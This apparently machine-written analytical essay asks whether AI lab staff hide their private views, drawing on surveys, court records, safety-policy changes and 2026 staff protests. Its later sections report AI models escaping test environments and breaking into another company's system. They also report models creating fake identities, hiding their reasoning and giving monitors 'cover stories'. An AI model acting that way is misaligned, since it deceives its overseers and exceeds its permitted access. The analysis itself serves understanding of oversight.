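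Asking one group directly with their names attached and another anonymously is much more efficient than a list experiment. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 14 points. But this design depends on staff believing the promise of anonymity, which matters much less in a list experiment. The better method therefore depends on how suspicious staff are, and researchers most want to hear from the most suspicious.

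Research on other subjects suggests that large gaps between public and private views are uncommon. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined 30 years of list experiments and compared them with direct questions on the same subjects. The differences were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. The hypothetical 15-point gap would therefore be unusually large, so outsiders have good reason not to assume that most staff who publicly support a plan secretly reject it.

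Blair and his co-authors also explain that people are likely to misreport only if they have in mind someone whose opinion matters to them, and think this person could find out their answer, would prefer a particular one, and would punish them for giving another. An engineer filling in a survey at home may meet only some of these conditions, but she meets them all on a conference panel with her manager in the front row. The usual gap of under 10 points is between two ways of asking survey questions, neither of which is much like speaking in public. The gap between what she says on the panel and what she privately thinks could be considerably larger.

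## What leaks, court records and private forecasts show

Documents that people wrote without expecting outsiders to read them can reveal private views more directly than surveys of staff can. Outsiders can sometimes compare such a document with what the same person or company was telling others at the time. A difference can also come from a change of mind or from confidentiality, so it matters when each statement was made, and to whom.

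### Two gaps that outsiders could measure

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote in his own appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

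NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent, on the engineers' estimate, and 0.025 per cent on the managers'. The early loss was therefore almost 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman didn't conclude that the managers were lying. He thought they might have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. In a later memoir, he describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. The engineers put it at about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000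 when Feynman pressed him. Feynman therefore showed a large gap between engineers and managers, but not that anyone said one thing privately and another publicly.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the oil company's internal knowledge with its public message. It checks all the known projections of global warming that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 against the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil paid for a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". The company denies misleading anyone. The gap was between its scientists and the people who wrote its advertisements. The scientists were not falsifying their views, since they had published many of their projections in journals.

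In both cases, people inside an organisation had given numerical answers to much the same question the organisation was answering in public, and later events showed who was closer to the truth. Supran and his co-authors also analysed every projection they could find, rather than selecting a few embarrassing ones.

None of the AI cases has all of this, and the last kind of evidence may never exist for the risk of extinction. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. Ten safe years would have a 90 per cent chance on the first estimate and 99 per cent on the second, so they would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what AI companies' staff wrote and when they wrote it.

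### The private writings of OpenAI's founders

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and later sued it, claiming it had abandoned that mission. The dispute has made public some private writing by several founders. They were executives dealing with each other and with a major funder, so their position was quite different from that of the engineer on her panel.

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish. A month later Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI released the exchange itself in 2024.

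The announcement was true, since OpenAI's researchers did publish, but the founders did not mention that they expected to stop, or that openness was partly a way to attract staff. In April 2018 OpenAI said in its charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. Until then the founders were withholding a plan, which is closer to self-censorship than to preference falsification, though the difference might matter little to someone who joined in 2016 because she believed in open research.

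In September 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk over whether to set up a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his notes to himself, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in January 2026 in the order that sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026).

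On 6 November Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that Musk could correctly complain that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting to create a for-profit without him.

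Of the documents to emerge from AI companies, this note comes closest to showing a gap between a person's private and stated preferences. The note and the assurance concern the same question at about the same time, and Brockman himself recognised that they differed.

The context makes Brockman's meaning less certain. Musk's lawyers wrote that the entry followed a meeting with Sutskever, whereas Fortune puts it after the meeting with Musk. OpenAI's reply, *The truth Elon left out*, gives a fuller version that begins with remarks labelled "sam" and "ilya", so part of the entry records what other people said. The sentence about a lie is also conditional, and Brockman may have been warning against a promise he didn't want to break. OpenAI did not set up its for-profit arm until March 2019, 16 months later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reports that the judge thought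 Brockman's musings could be interpreted in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud. Her order left it to a jury to decide whether Musk was right.

The remark about a billion dollars attracted more attention at the trial, but it is weaker evidence. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Fortune dates the remark weeks before the November assurance, so the two accounts may refer to different assurances. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion. The note shows a financial motive that Brockman did not advertise, but it does not contradict his public one, because a person can want both a fortune and AI that benefits humanity.

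If Brockman did mislead Musk, Kuran's theory may not be needed to explain it. Musk had money and influence, and the other founders wanted to avoid a fight with him. Misleading a business partner for such reasons is ordinary deception, and it is weak evidence about whether an engineer who fears her colleagues' disapproval will praise a plan she doubts.

### Why leaks look worse than the average message

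Lawyers and journalists choose which private documents the public sees, and people rarely leak messages that match what their authors say publicly. Suppose a company's staff write 100,000 messages about strategy in a year, and one in a thousand contradicts its author's public statements. Those 100 messages would be more than enough for a newspaper series or a lawsuit, even though the other 99.9 per cent match.

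Both sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI selected evidence. His lawyers quoted Brockman's admission that the founders wanted a for-profit company, while OpenAI published the surrounding lines and other material that made Musk look bad. The record is more complete when each side has a reason to supply what the other left out. Most leaks to journalists lack this check, because the company often declines to release anything further.

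People also write for an audience in private. Sutskever was writing to the people who funded and ran OpenAI, and may have wanted to sound hard-headed. People in the group chats and anonymous briefings of autumn 2026 may also have tailored what they said to their audience.

Brockman was apparently writing for himself, so he had nobody to impress. But people also use private notes to try out ideas that they later reject, and a note written in anger may not express a settled preference. In court, he called reading the entries aloud "very painful" but said he wasn't ashamed of any of them, according to FeedBagel's news summary *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit*.

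A reader can partly correct for selection by asking how many documents somebody searched to find a quotation. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen emails about safety testing contradict the company's public claims, the company has a serious problem, but it might not if a lawyer found those 20 by searching a million emails.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its responsible scaling policy. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. Many outsiders had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would pause, even on its own, if its safeguards fell behind its models. If its leaders never expected to keep that promise, they had been misrepresenting their intentions since 2023.

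According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. This is the engineer's second-best reasoning. The same argument was available in 2023, so it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic's position changed in 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *We're not ready*, led the work on the new policy. By his own account, he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. For about a year, outsiders could cite the pledge as a reason to trust Anthropic while Karnofsky, an adviser whose main job was the policy, was trying to remove it.

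That looks more like confidentiality than falsification. Companies rarely announce internal arguments about their policies, and thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the original pledge was made. Karnofsky says he never thought careful companies should slow down while others carried on. METR's 2023 public case for such policies, which he worked on, suggested an escape clause for that situation. Accusing him of falsifying his preference would require a statement from 2025 in which he vouched for the pledge while wanting to drop it.

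Some of his colleagues may have given such assurances. One critic of Anthropic claims that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, even if it later wanted to change course. Karnofsky couldn't recall hearing this first-hand, but he accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The employees may have believed what they said and been mistaken, or they may have misrepresented their views while privately expecting the company to give way under pressure. It is impossible to tell which from the critic's account, because it contains only what they told him.

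When Anthropic announced the change, it said it had hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It had also believed that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, this might be a good moment to press other companies and governments to act. On this account, the company adapted to disappointing political events, which would be a change of mind.

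But Anthropic wrote this in 2026, when it had a decision to defend. An internal estimate from 2024 of how likely it was to pause would be much better evidence. An estimate of 80 per cent would mean that its leaders changed their minds later, while one of 5 per cent would mean that they misled any recruits they allowed to believe the pledge was firm.

GovAI reports a second reason for the rewrite. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a certain level of ability could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky, a current employee, says under his own name that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of that level, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. This pressure differs from the one on the engineer at her panel because the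 audience is inside the company.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

In 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported that about half of the OpenAI employees who answered an internal survey expected artificial general intelligence within 15 years. In its charter, OpenAI had told the public only that the timeline was uncertain. A roughly even split among respondents is consistent with that statement, so the survey doesn't reveal a hidden view.

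Anthropic used its more recent surveys of technical staff to help decide whether a model had reached one of the thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and a model that reached it required stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the survey results in system cards, its reports on how it tested each model.

| Model | Date of system card | Staff surveyed | Result |
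|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | None thought it could replace a junior researcher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | None thought it had reached the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | Five initially did not choose the lowest answer |

Anthropic had each participant in its Opus 4 survey spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, then asked whether it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. The company would treat the survey as ruling this out if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below 3 times. All four participants said no, but the sample was very small. If 30 per cent of the wider staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of four would still have had a 24 per cent chance of including none of them.

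The survey for Opus 4.5 was larger and its results more mixed. Anthropic recruited the 18 participants mainly from its 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Half of them said that the model had at least doubled their productivity. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, but nobody thought it had reached the threshold. The median gain was 100 per cent, or 2 times, safely below the limit. The mean was 220 per cent, or 3.2 times, so a limit based on the mean would have given a different result. (Anthropic had chosen the median in May, before it knew these figures.)

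The published answers don't conflict with Anthropic's conclusion, and the company disclosed the two awkward opinions. It had reason to take them seriously, because the model also scored 0.604 on a set of automated research tests. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the threshold.

The Opus 4.6 survey is the most relevant to preference falsification, because some answers changed after the company talked to the respondents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five chose an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

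Anthropic then messaged those five directly. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic that the company's summary was therefore inaccurate, and expected a correction.

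These employees may have misunderstood a confusing question. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Still, an employee who hears from her employer about a particular answer may reasonably feel that it was the wrong one.

Following up only with people who gave one answer can also distort a result, even if nobody pressures them to change it. Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model will probably qualify, but 2 of them misread the form and choose the lowest answer. Of the other 12, 3 misread it and choose an answer that counts as "probably" or higher. The first count is 5. If the company questions only those 5, the 3 who misread the form correct their answers and the count drops to 2. Nobody discovers the other 2 mistakes, so the final count is half of the true 4.

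METR also criticised the wording. Anthropic called the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the top that it would be one of the company's main ways of deciding whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. It introduced the most important question as one about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. An engineer who wanted to be helpful could tell which answer would cause less trouble. She also couldn't express much doubt, since someone who put the chance at 40 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 0.1 per cent. METR recommended that Anthropic consider letting people write any number they liked, as Feynman did with his slips of paper.

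Staff did not answer these surveys anonymously. Anthropic knew who the five people were, since it was able to message them. The *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic's form for a separate study of how employees use AI, begins with a field for the respondent's name. The surveys therefore show what staff tell their employer, which may differ from both what they say on panels and what they privately think.

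An honest answer can still be wrong. METR doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them, partly because of its own experiment with early-2025 tools. Experienced programmers in that experiment thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. If Opus 4.6 turned out to be better than staff had estimated, that would not prove that they had hidden anything. METR agreed that the risk from the model automating research was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, including its own tests.

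### Tom Cunningham's complaint

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites WIRED's sources, who said he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two team members leaving. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces a WIRED passage in which OpenAI says it only expanded the team's scope.

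Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* presents the memo as part of the same dispute. A manager could use Kwon's words either to broaden a team's work or to discourage bad news.

Cunningham was closer to an ordinary employee than Brockman or Altman, and his message concerned the work he knew best. But the reports contain no public statement by him that contradicts it. He complained about what the company allowed its researchers to publish, which is evidence that the company censored them, not that he publicly praised a policy he disliked.

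Outsiders could still get the wrong idea even if every researcher is honest and every published study is accurate. Suppose OpenAI's economists complete ten studies, of which five find that AI is good for workers and five find that it is bad. If the company publishes all five encouraging studies and only one discouraging one, 83 per cent of the published studies are positive, although the full set is evenly split. This resembles the gap between the findings of ExxonMobil's scientists and the claims in its advertisements.

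Nobody outside OpenAI can check the complaint, because that would require the company's full set of economic findings, published and unpublished. Cunningham also sent his message as he was leaving, when people may speak more freely but may also feel most aggrieved. According to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, he went on to work on how to measure AI capabilities.

Some such complaints are public. When Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy, left OpenAI in 2024, he listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons in a public post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. His post was milder than Cunningham's message, which might equally reflect different audiences or different experiences a year apart.

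### Warning investors about extinction

Anthropic's executives have also described the dangers of AI in a document where a false statement could cost the company money. Under American securities law, investors can sue over an important misstatement or omission in share offering documents, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

Anthropic filed those papers confidentially in June 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) describes a version that Reuters and other outlets saw in September, before the company made it public. That version already contained the warning of existential risks, and Anthropic kept it in the version it published on 26 October. Comparing the two reveals much less than comparing a diary with a speech would, because whoever wrote the first version expected the public to read a later one.

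The threat of lawsuits makes the extinction warning in Anthropic's S-1 less informative. A company may have to pay damages if it leaves out a risk, but it loses very little by mentioning an unlikely one. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent could both approve a sentence saying that it might happen. The listed risks also include the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders and lawyers do not consider the danger too absurd to mention, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is.

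Some of the narrower admissions are more useful. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic as saying in a filing that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". CBS News also reports a warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and add safeguards. An Anthropic engineer who told a panel that the company's tests can establish that a model is safe would be contradicting the filing.

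The September version also lets outsiders compare Amodei's public call for slower AI development with his company's financial plans. Less than three weeks after he published it, the Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. The spending doesn't necessarily mean that he opposes a slowdown, because Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models, and Amodei asked for limits that would apply to its rivals too. Until such limits exist, a chief executive could sign the same contracts whether he sincerely wanted the limits or was only pretending to. The terms of the contracts would reveal more than the total, particularly whether Anthropic had kept the right to delay or cancel its orders if governments agreed on a slower pace.

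## Whether staff changed their minds or only began to speak in 2026

Laboratory staff warned the public about AI much more bluntly in the second half of 2026 than they had before. Either many of them had become more worried, or they had been worried for years and only then began to say so. The second possibility would fit a pattern that Kuran (1989) noticed in revolutions. He points out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile.

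### How speech spreads among ten employees

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Once enough of them lost their fear, open opposition could grow very quickly. His model uses thresholds, as the sociologist Granovetter (1978) had to explain riots. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before she will. People with a threshold of 0 per cent, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act even if no one else has, while those with a threshold of 100 per cent never act.

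Suppose ten employees privately doubt their company's plan, and each will say so in public only once a certain share of the group has done so. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person speaks, which brings the share to 10 per cent. Everyone else needs at least 20 per cent, so nobody follows, and an outsider sees one unhappy employee and nine who seem satisfied.

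Now suppose one of the two people at 20 per cent lowers her threshold to 10:

| Share already speaking | Threshold of the next person | Total then speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2 |
| 20% | 20% | 3 |
| 30% | 30% | 4 |
| 40% | 40% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 60% | 60% | 7 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 |
| 90% | 100% | 9 |

The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46 per cent, but the number of speakers has risen from one to nine. If instead the seven people with thresholds of 30 per cent or more had each lowered them by 10 points, the average would have fallen to 40 per cent and the first speaker would still be alone. A small hidden change can therefore have a greater public effect than a large one.

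Speech can also spread without any change in thresholds. If the nine people with thresholds of 80 per cent or less all spoke on the same morning, each would see enough colleagues speaking to keep speaking herself. The original ten thresholds are therefore compatible with either one speaker or nine. An open letter can move a group from the first state to the second because its organisers collect names quietly and publish them together.

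A threshold depends on both private views and outside pressure. Return to the engineer, who values speaking truthfully at 8 units, and ignore her option of staying silent. Suppose praise for the plan earns her 20 units of approval when nobody criticises it and proportionally less as critics multiply, while criticism earns her nothing at first and 20 units once everyone joins in. If *s* is the share of colleagues who criticise the plan, she breaks even when

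20*s* + 8 = 20(1 − *s*)

which gives a threshold of 30 per cent. If a frightening incident makes truthfulness worth 12 units to her, her threshold falls to 20 per cent. But it also falls to 20 per cent if her doubts stay the same and praise becomes less rewarding, earning at most 15 units. Her colleagues would see her speak at the same moment in both cases. To learn whether she changed her mind, an outsider would need to know what she thought beforehand.

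Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that commentators lost important things in applying Granovetter's model to the Arab Spring. The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone watches the whole group, but people plausibly respond more to those they know. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* uses a computer simulation of Kuran's theory to examine how the spread depends on what each person knows about everyone else, and it treats sweeping cascades as rare. An engineer may know what her own team thinks but not what the rest of the company thinks, so a group chat with members from many teams could matter as much as a change in anyone's courage.

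### From July to September

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in the week before 28 July. Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that two OpenAI test models had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into another company's internal system. Other cases followed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, as well as 19 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, according to nine people cited in the Irish Times' longer version of Isaac and Conger's article.

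On 28 July more than a thousand staff published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements the same day, and Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman admitted to "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's unreleased models. Axios also reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

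Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

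Axios judged that the post became much more explosive when Hubinger backed it. He resembles the second speaker in the ten-person example. Coxon had already left the company, so colleagues could regard him as an exception, whereas Hubinger ran a team there and planned to stay. By the end of that week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had said that AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, had written that he was worried AI would "kill us all". But the press named only a handful of current employees who followed Coxon, out of workforces of thousands. If this was a cascade, either it stopped early or most of it took place in private.

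### What Coxon said about his colleagues

Coxon discussed his decision with "many" colleagues before he left, and found broad agreement that the industry's course was risky. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he says they had accepted that the race was happening, so they stayed and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. He calls this an "atmosphere of almost resignation".

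On this account, his colleagues stay silent mainly because they see no point in speaking, rather than because they fear punishment. They may be sincere when they defend their company's plan as second best. They could still change their minds about speaking if many others spoke too. An engineer who thinks one remark is useless might reasonably think a thousand would be useful, and she would then lose her reason for staying silent.

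Coxon also told TIME that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded. He attributes this partly to leaks at OpenAI, which made it hard to speak candidly inside the company or to tell what executives really thought. This limits his best-known claim, that executives and senior researchers fear more in private than they admit to the press. TechSpot dates his move from OpenAI to Anthropic to July 2026, though TIME says only that he moved earlier in the year. If TechSpot is right, he spent most of the three years at OpenAI and only about two months at Anthropic. Marks and Hubinger, who have longer experience of Anthropic, supported him, but neither can confirm what OpenAI's executives privately think.

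### The group chats and the coalition

Anthropic staff discussed the resignation in a group chat that the New York Times saw. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote, adding, "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called that a good thing. A dozen employees said that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar conversations in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the letters they had signed and the chats they belonged to.

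In Kuran's account of Eastern Europe before 1989, citizens hid their views from each other, so each underestimated how many others agreed. Members of the Anthropic chat, however, evidently knew that others shared Coxon's worry. This pluralistic ignorance can't have kept them quiet, although it may have been common among colleagues outside the chat. The people who had misjudged private opinion were mostly outsiders. thezvi had already written in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the July letter showed support to be "stronger than we thought".

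On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group, which began as a small side project, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told staff who were thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

A coalition could help staff coordinate by privately asking each of the ten employees how many others would have to speak out with her. If it found that nine would speak out together, it could tell them so. But staff would first have to tell the organisers the views they are afraid to attach to their names. The Irish Times does not mention any such scheme or give a membership figure, so the coalition's existence is evidence that some staff wanted to act together, but not of how many.

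### The November report on unreleased models

The complaints became more specific on 24 November, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her more than two dozen sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

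This is closer to rejecting the companies' strategy than the September posts were, because staged release assumes that a company can eventually release a model. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff also argued over whether to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

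Mills describes her sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them worked outside the two companies. "Many employees" is their description, with no number given. The sources could all have been describing the same few meetings, but with two dozen of them, the story is unlikely to have come from one disgruntled team.

### Three ways to produce the same public record

Suppose a company has 100 staff, of whom 5 publicly called for slower development in June and 50 did so in September. These invented figures show three ways it could have happened:

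| Explanation | Privately want a slowdown, June | Privately want a slowdown, September | Publicly call for one, June | Publicly call for one, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking became easier | 60 | 60 | 5 | 50 |
| The incident changed minds | 10 | 60 | 5 | 50 |
| A slowdown became the approved view | 30 | 30 | 5 | 50 |

Someone who reads only public statements can't distinguish these rows. Someone who also read private messages from June could tell the first row from the second, because doubts would be common in the first and rare in the second. Private messages from September would reveal the third row, because at least 20 of the 50 people who publicly called for a slowdown would not want one.

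### Doubts from before July

Staff wrote the quoted chat messages after Coxon resigned, so "what we've all been saying" is a later recollection and may not show that the doubts were old. *Now out of Never* explains that such recollections are unreliable because people who join a movement as it grows portray themselves as long-standing members. By September, an Anthropic employee who had thought little about extinction before the summer had a similar reason to remember worrying about it all along.

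Evidence with a known date is more useful, and some of it supports the view that staff already had doubts and only began to speak in 2026. Staff confided serious worries to Gladstone's interviewers more than two years before the Hugging Face incident, and six people signed the "right to warn" letter anonymously in 2024. So by 2024, at least some staff had doubts that they would not express under their own names.

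The general fear of AI was old by 2026 and not much of a secret. Altman and Amodei signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes two more departures in a single week of February 2026, those of an OpenAI researcher with ethical concerns and an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves".

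Google staff had also opposed their employer. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that in April 2026 more than 600 of them sent the chief executive a letter demanding that he refuse classified military work. After a similar campaign in 2018, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract. These employees objected to how the military would use AI, not to the pace of development, so their protest isn't evidence of hidden doubts about the race. It does suggest that some staff were willing to speak up before the summer's incidents.

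Connor Leahy, now the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, gives the clearest statement of the view that staff already had these concerns and have only recently begun to voice them. He told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist", and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". He made much the same complaint in 2023, so he did not invent it after the fact, though he has never been a neutral observer.

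Part of the change was in the audience. Fortune (2026) notes that American opinion on data centres shifted in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views within about a day, reached people who already distrusted the industry. The same post might have reached far fewer people in 2024, even if just as many staff had agreed with it.

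### New evidence over the summer

A source told Axios in August that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, was more specific, saying researchers were worried because the problem was "apparently more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Both accounts are second-hand, but Shipper's describes researchers correcting an earlier belief.

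Staff probably learned something from that summer. A safety researcher who had predicted such an escape for years may have become only slightly more confident, but the escape was major news to a colleague in pretraining who thought of loss of control as science fiction. TIME reports that the episode made this scenario seem plausible to Coxon. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* quotes him calling it a "warning shot", and he hoped such incidents would make it more realistic for American laboratories to agree on their pace.

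Yet he told the New York Times that his change of mind "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". He also said that it takes time to absorb emotionally that everything might go wrong. His belief seems to have strengthened slowly before his behaviour changed suddenly, which is consistent with the threshold model. In her public comment, Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, described a similarly gradual change. She said the technology had surprised her again every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions".

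Some staff may have changed their minds before the Hugging Face incident. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June, when internal tests revealed more persistent and capable models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* rightly treats this as personal experience. Axios said in September that its contacts inside the companies had sounded increasingly spooked for months. If these impressions are accurate, staff were reacting to the models themselves, and outsiders could see only the incident.

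The July letter is weaker evidence of the incident's effect than its date suggests. It concerns the automation of AI research and does not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI helped with the wording, and a thousand people signed it. The drafting and signing could have happened within about a week, but work on the letter more likely began before OpenAI's disclosure. The incident may still have persuaded hesitant people to sign a text that already existed.

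An incident can also make people speak without changing what they believe. An engineer who said in May that AI agents might escape and attack another company risked sounding far-fetched. In August she could point to a case that her employer or a competitor had admitted. Her private estimate might not have changed, but her colleagues could no longer dismiss it so easily.

Of everything staff said in 2026, the doubts that Mills reported are the hardest to explain as views they had long kept private. The doubts concerned a particular unreleased model, and nobody could have had an informed opinion about it before the company had trained and tested it. Staff might have held a general doubt for years, but their judgement that this model was unsafe to release must have been recent.

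### Agreement with the executives

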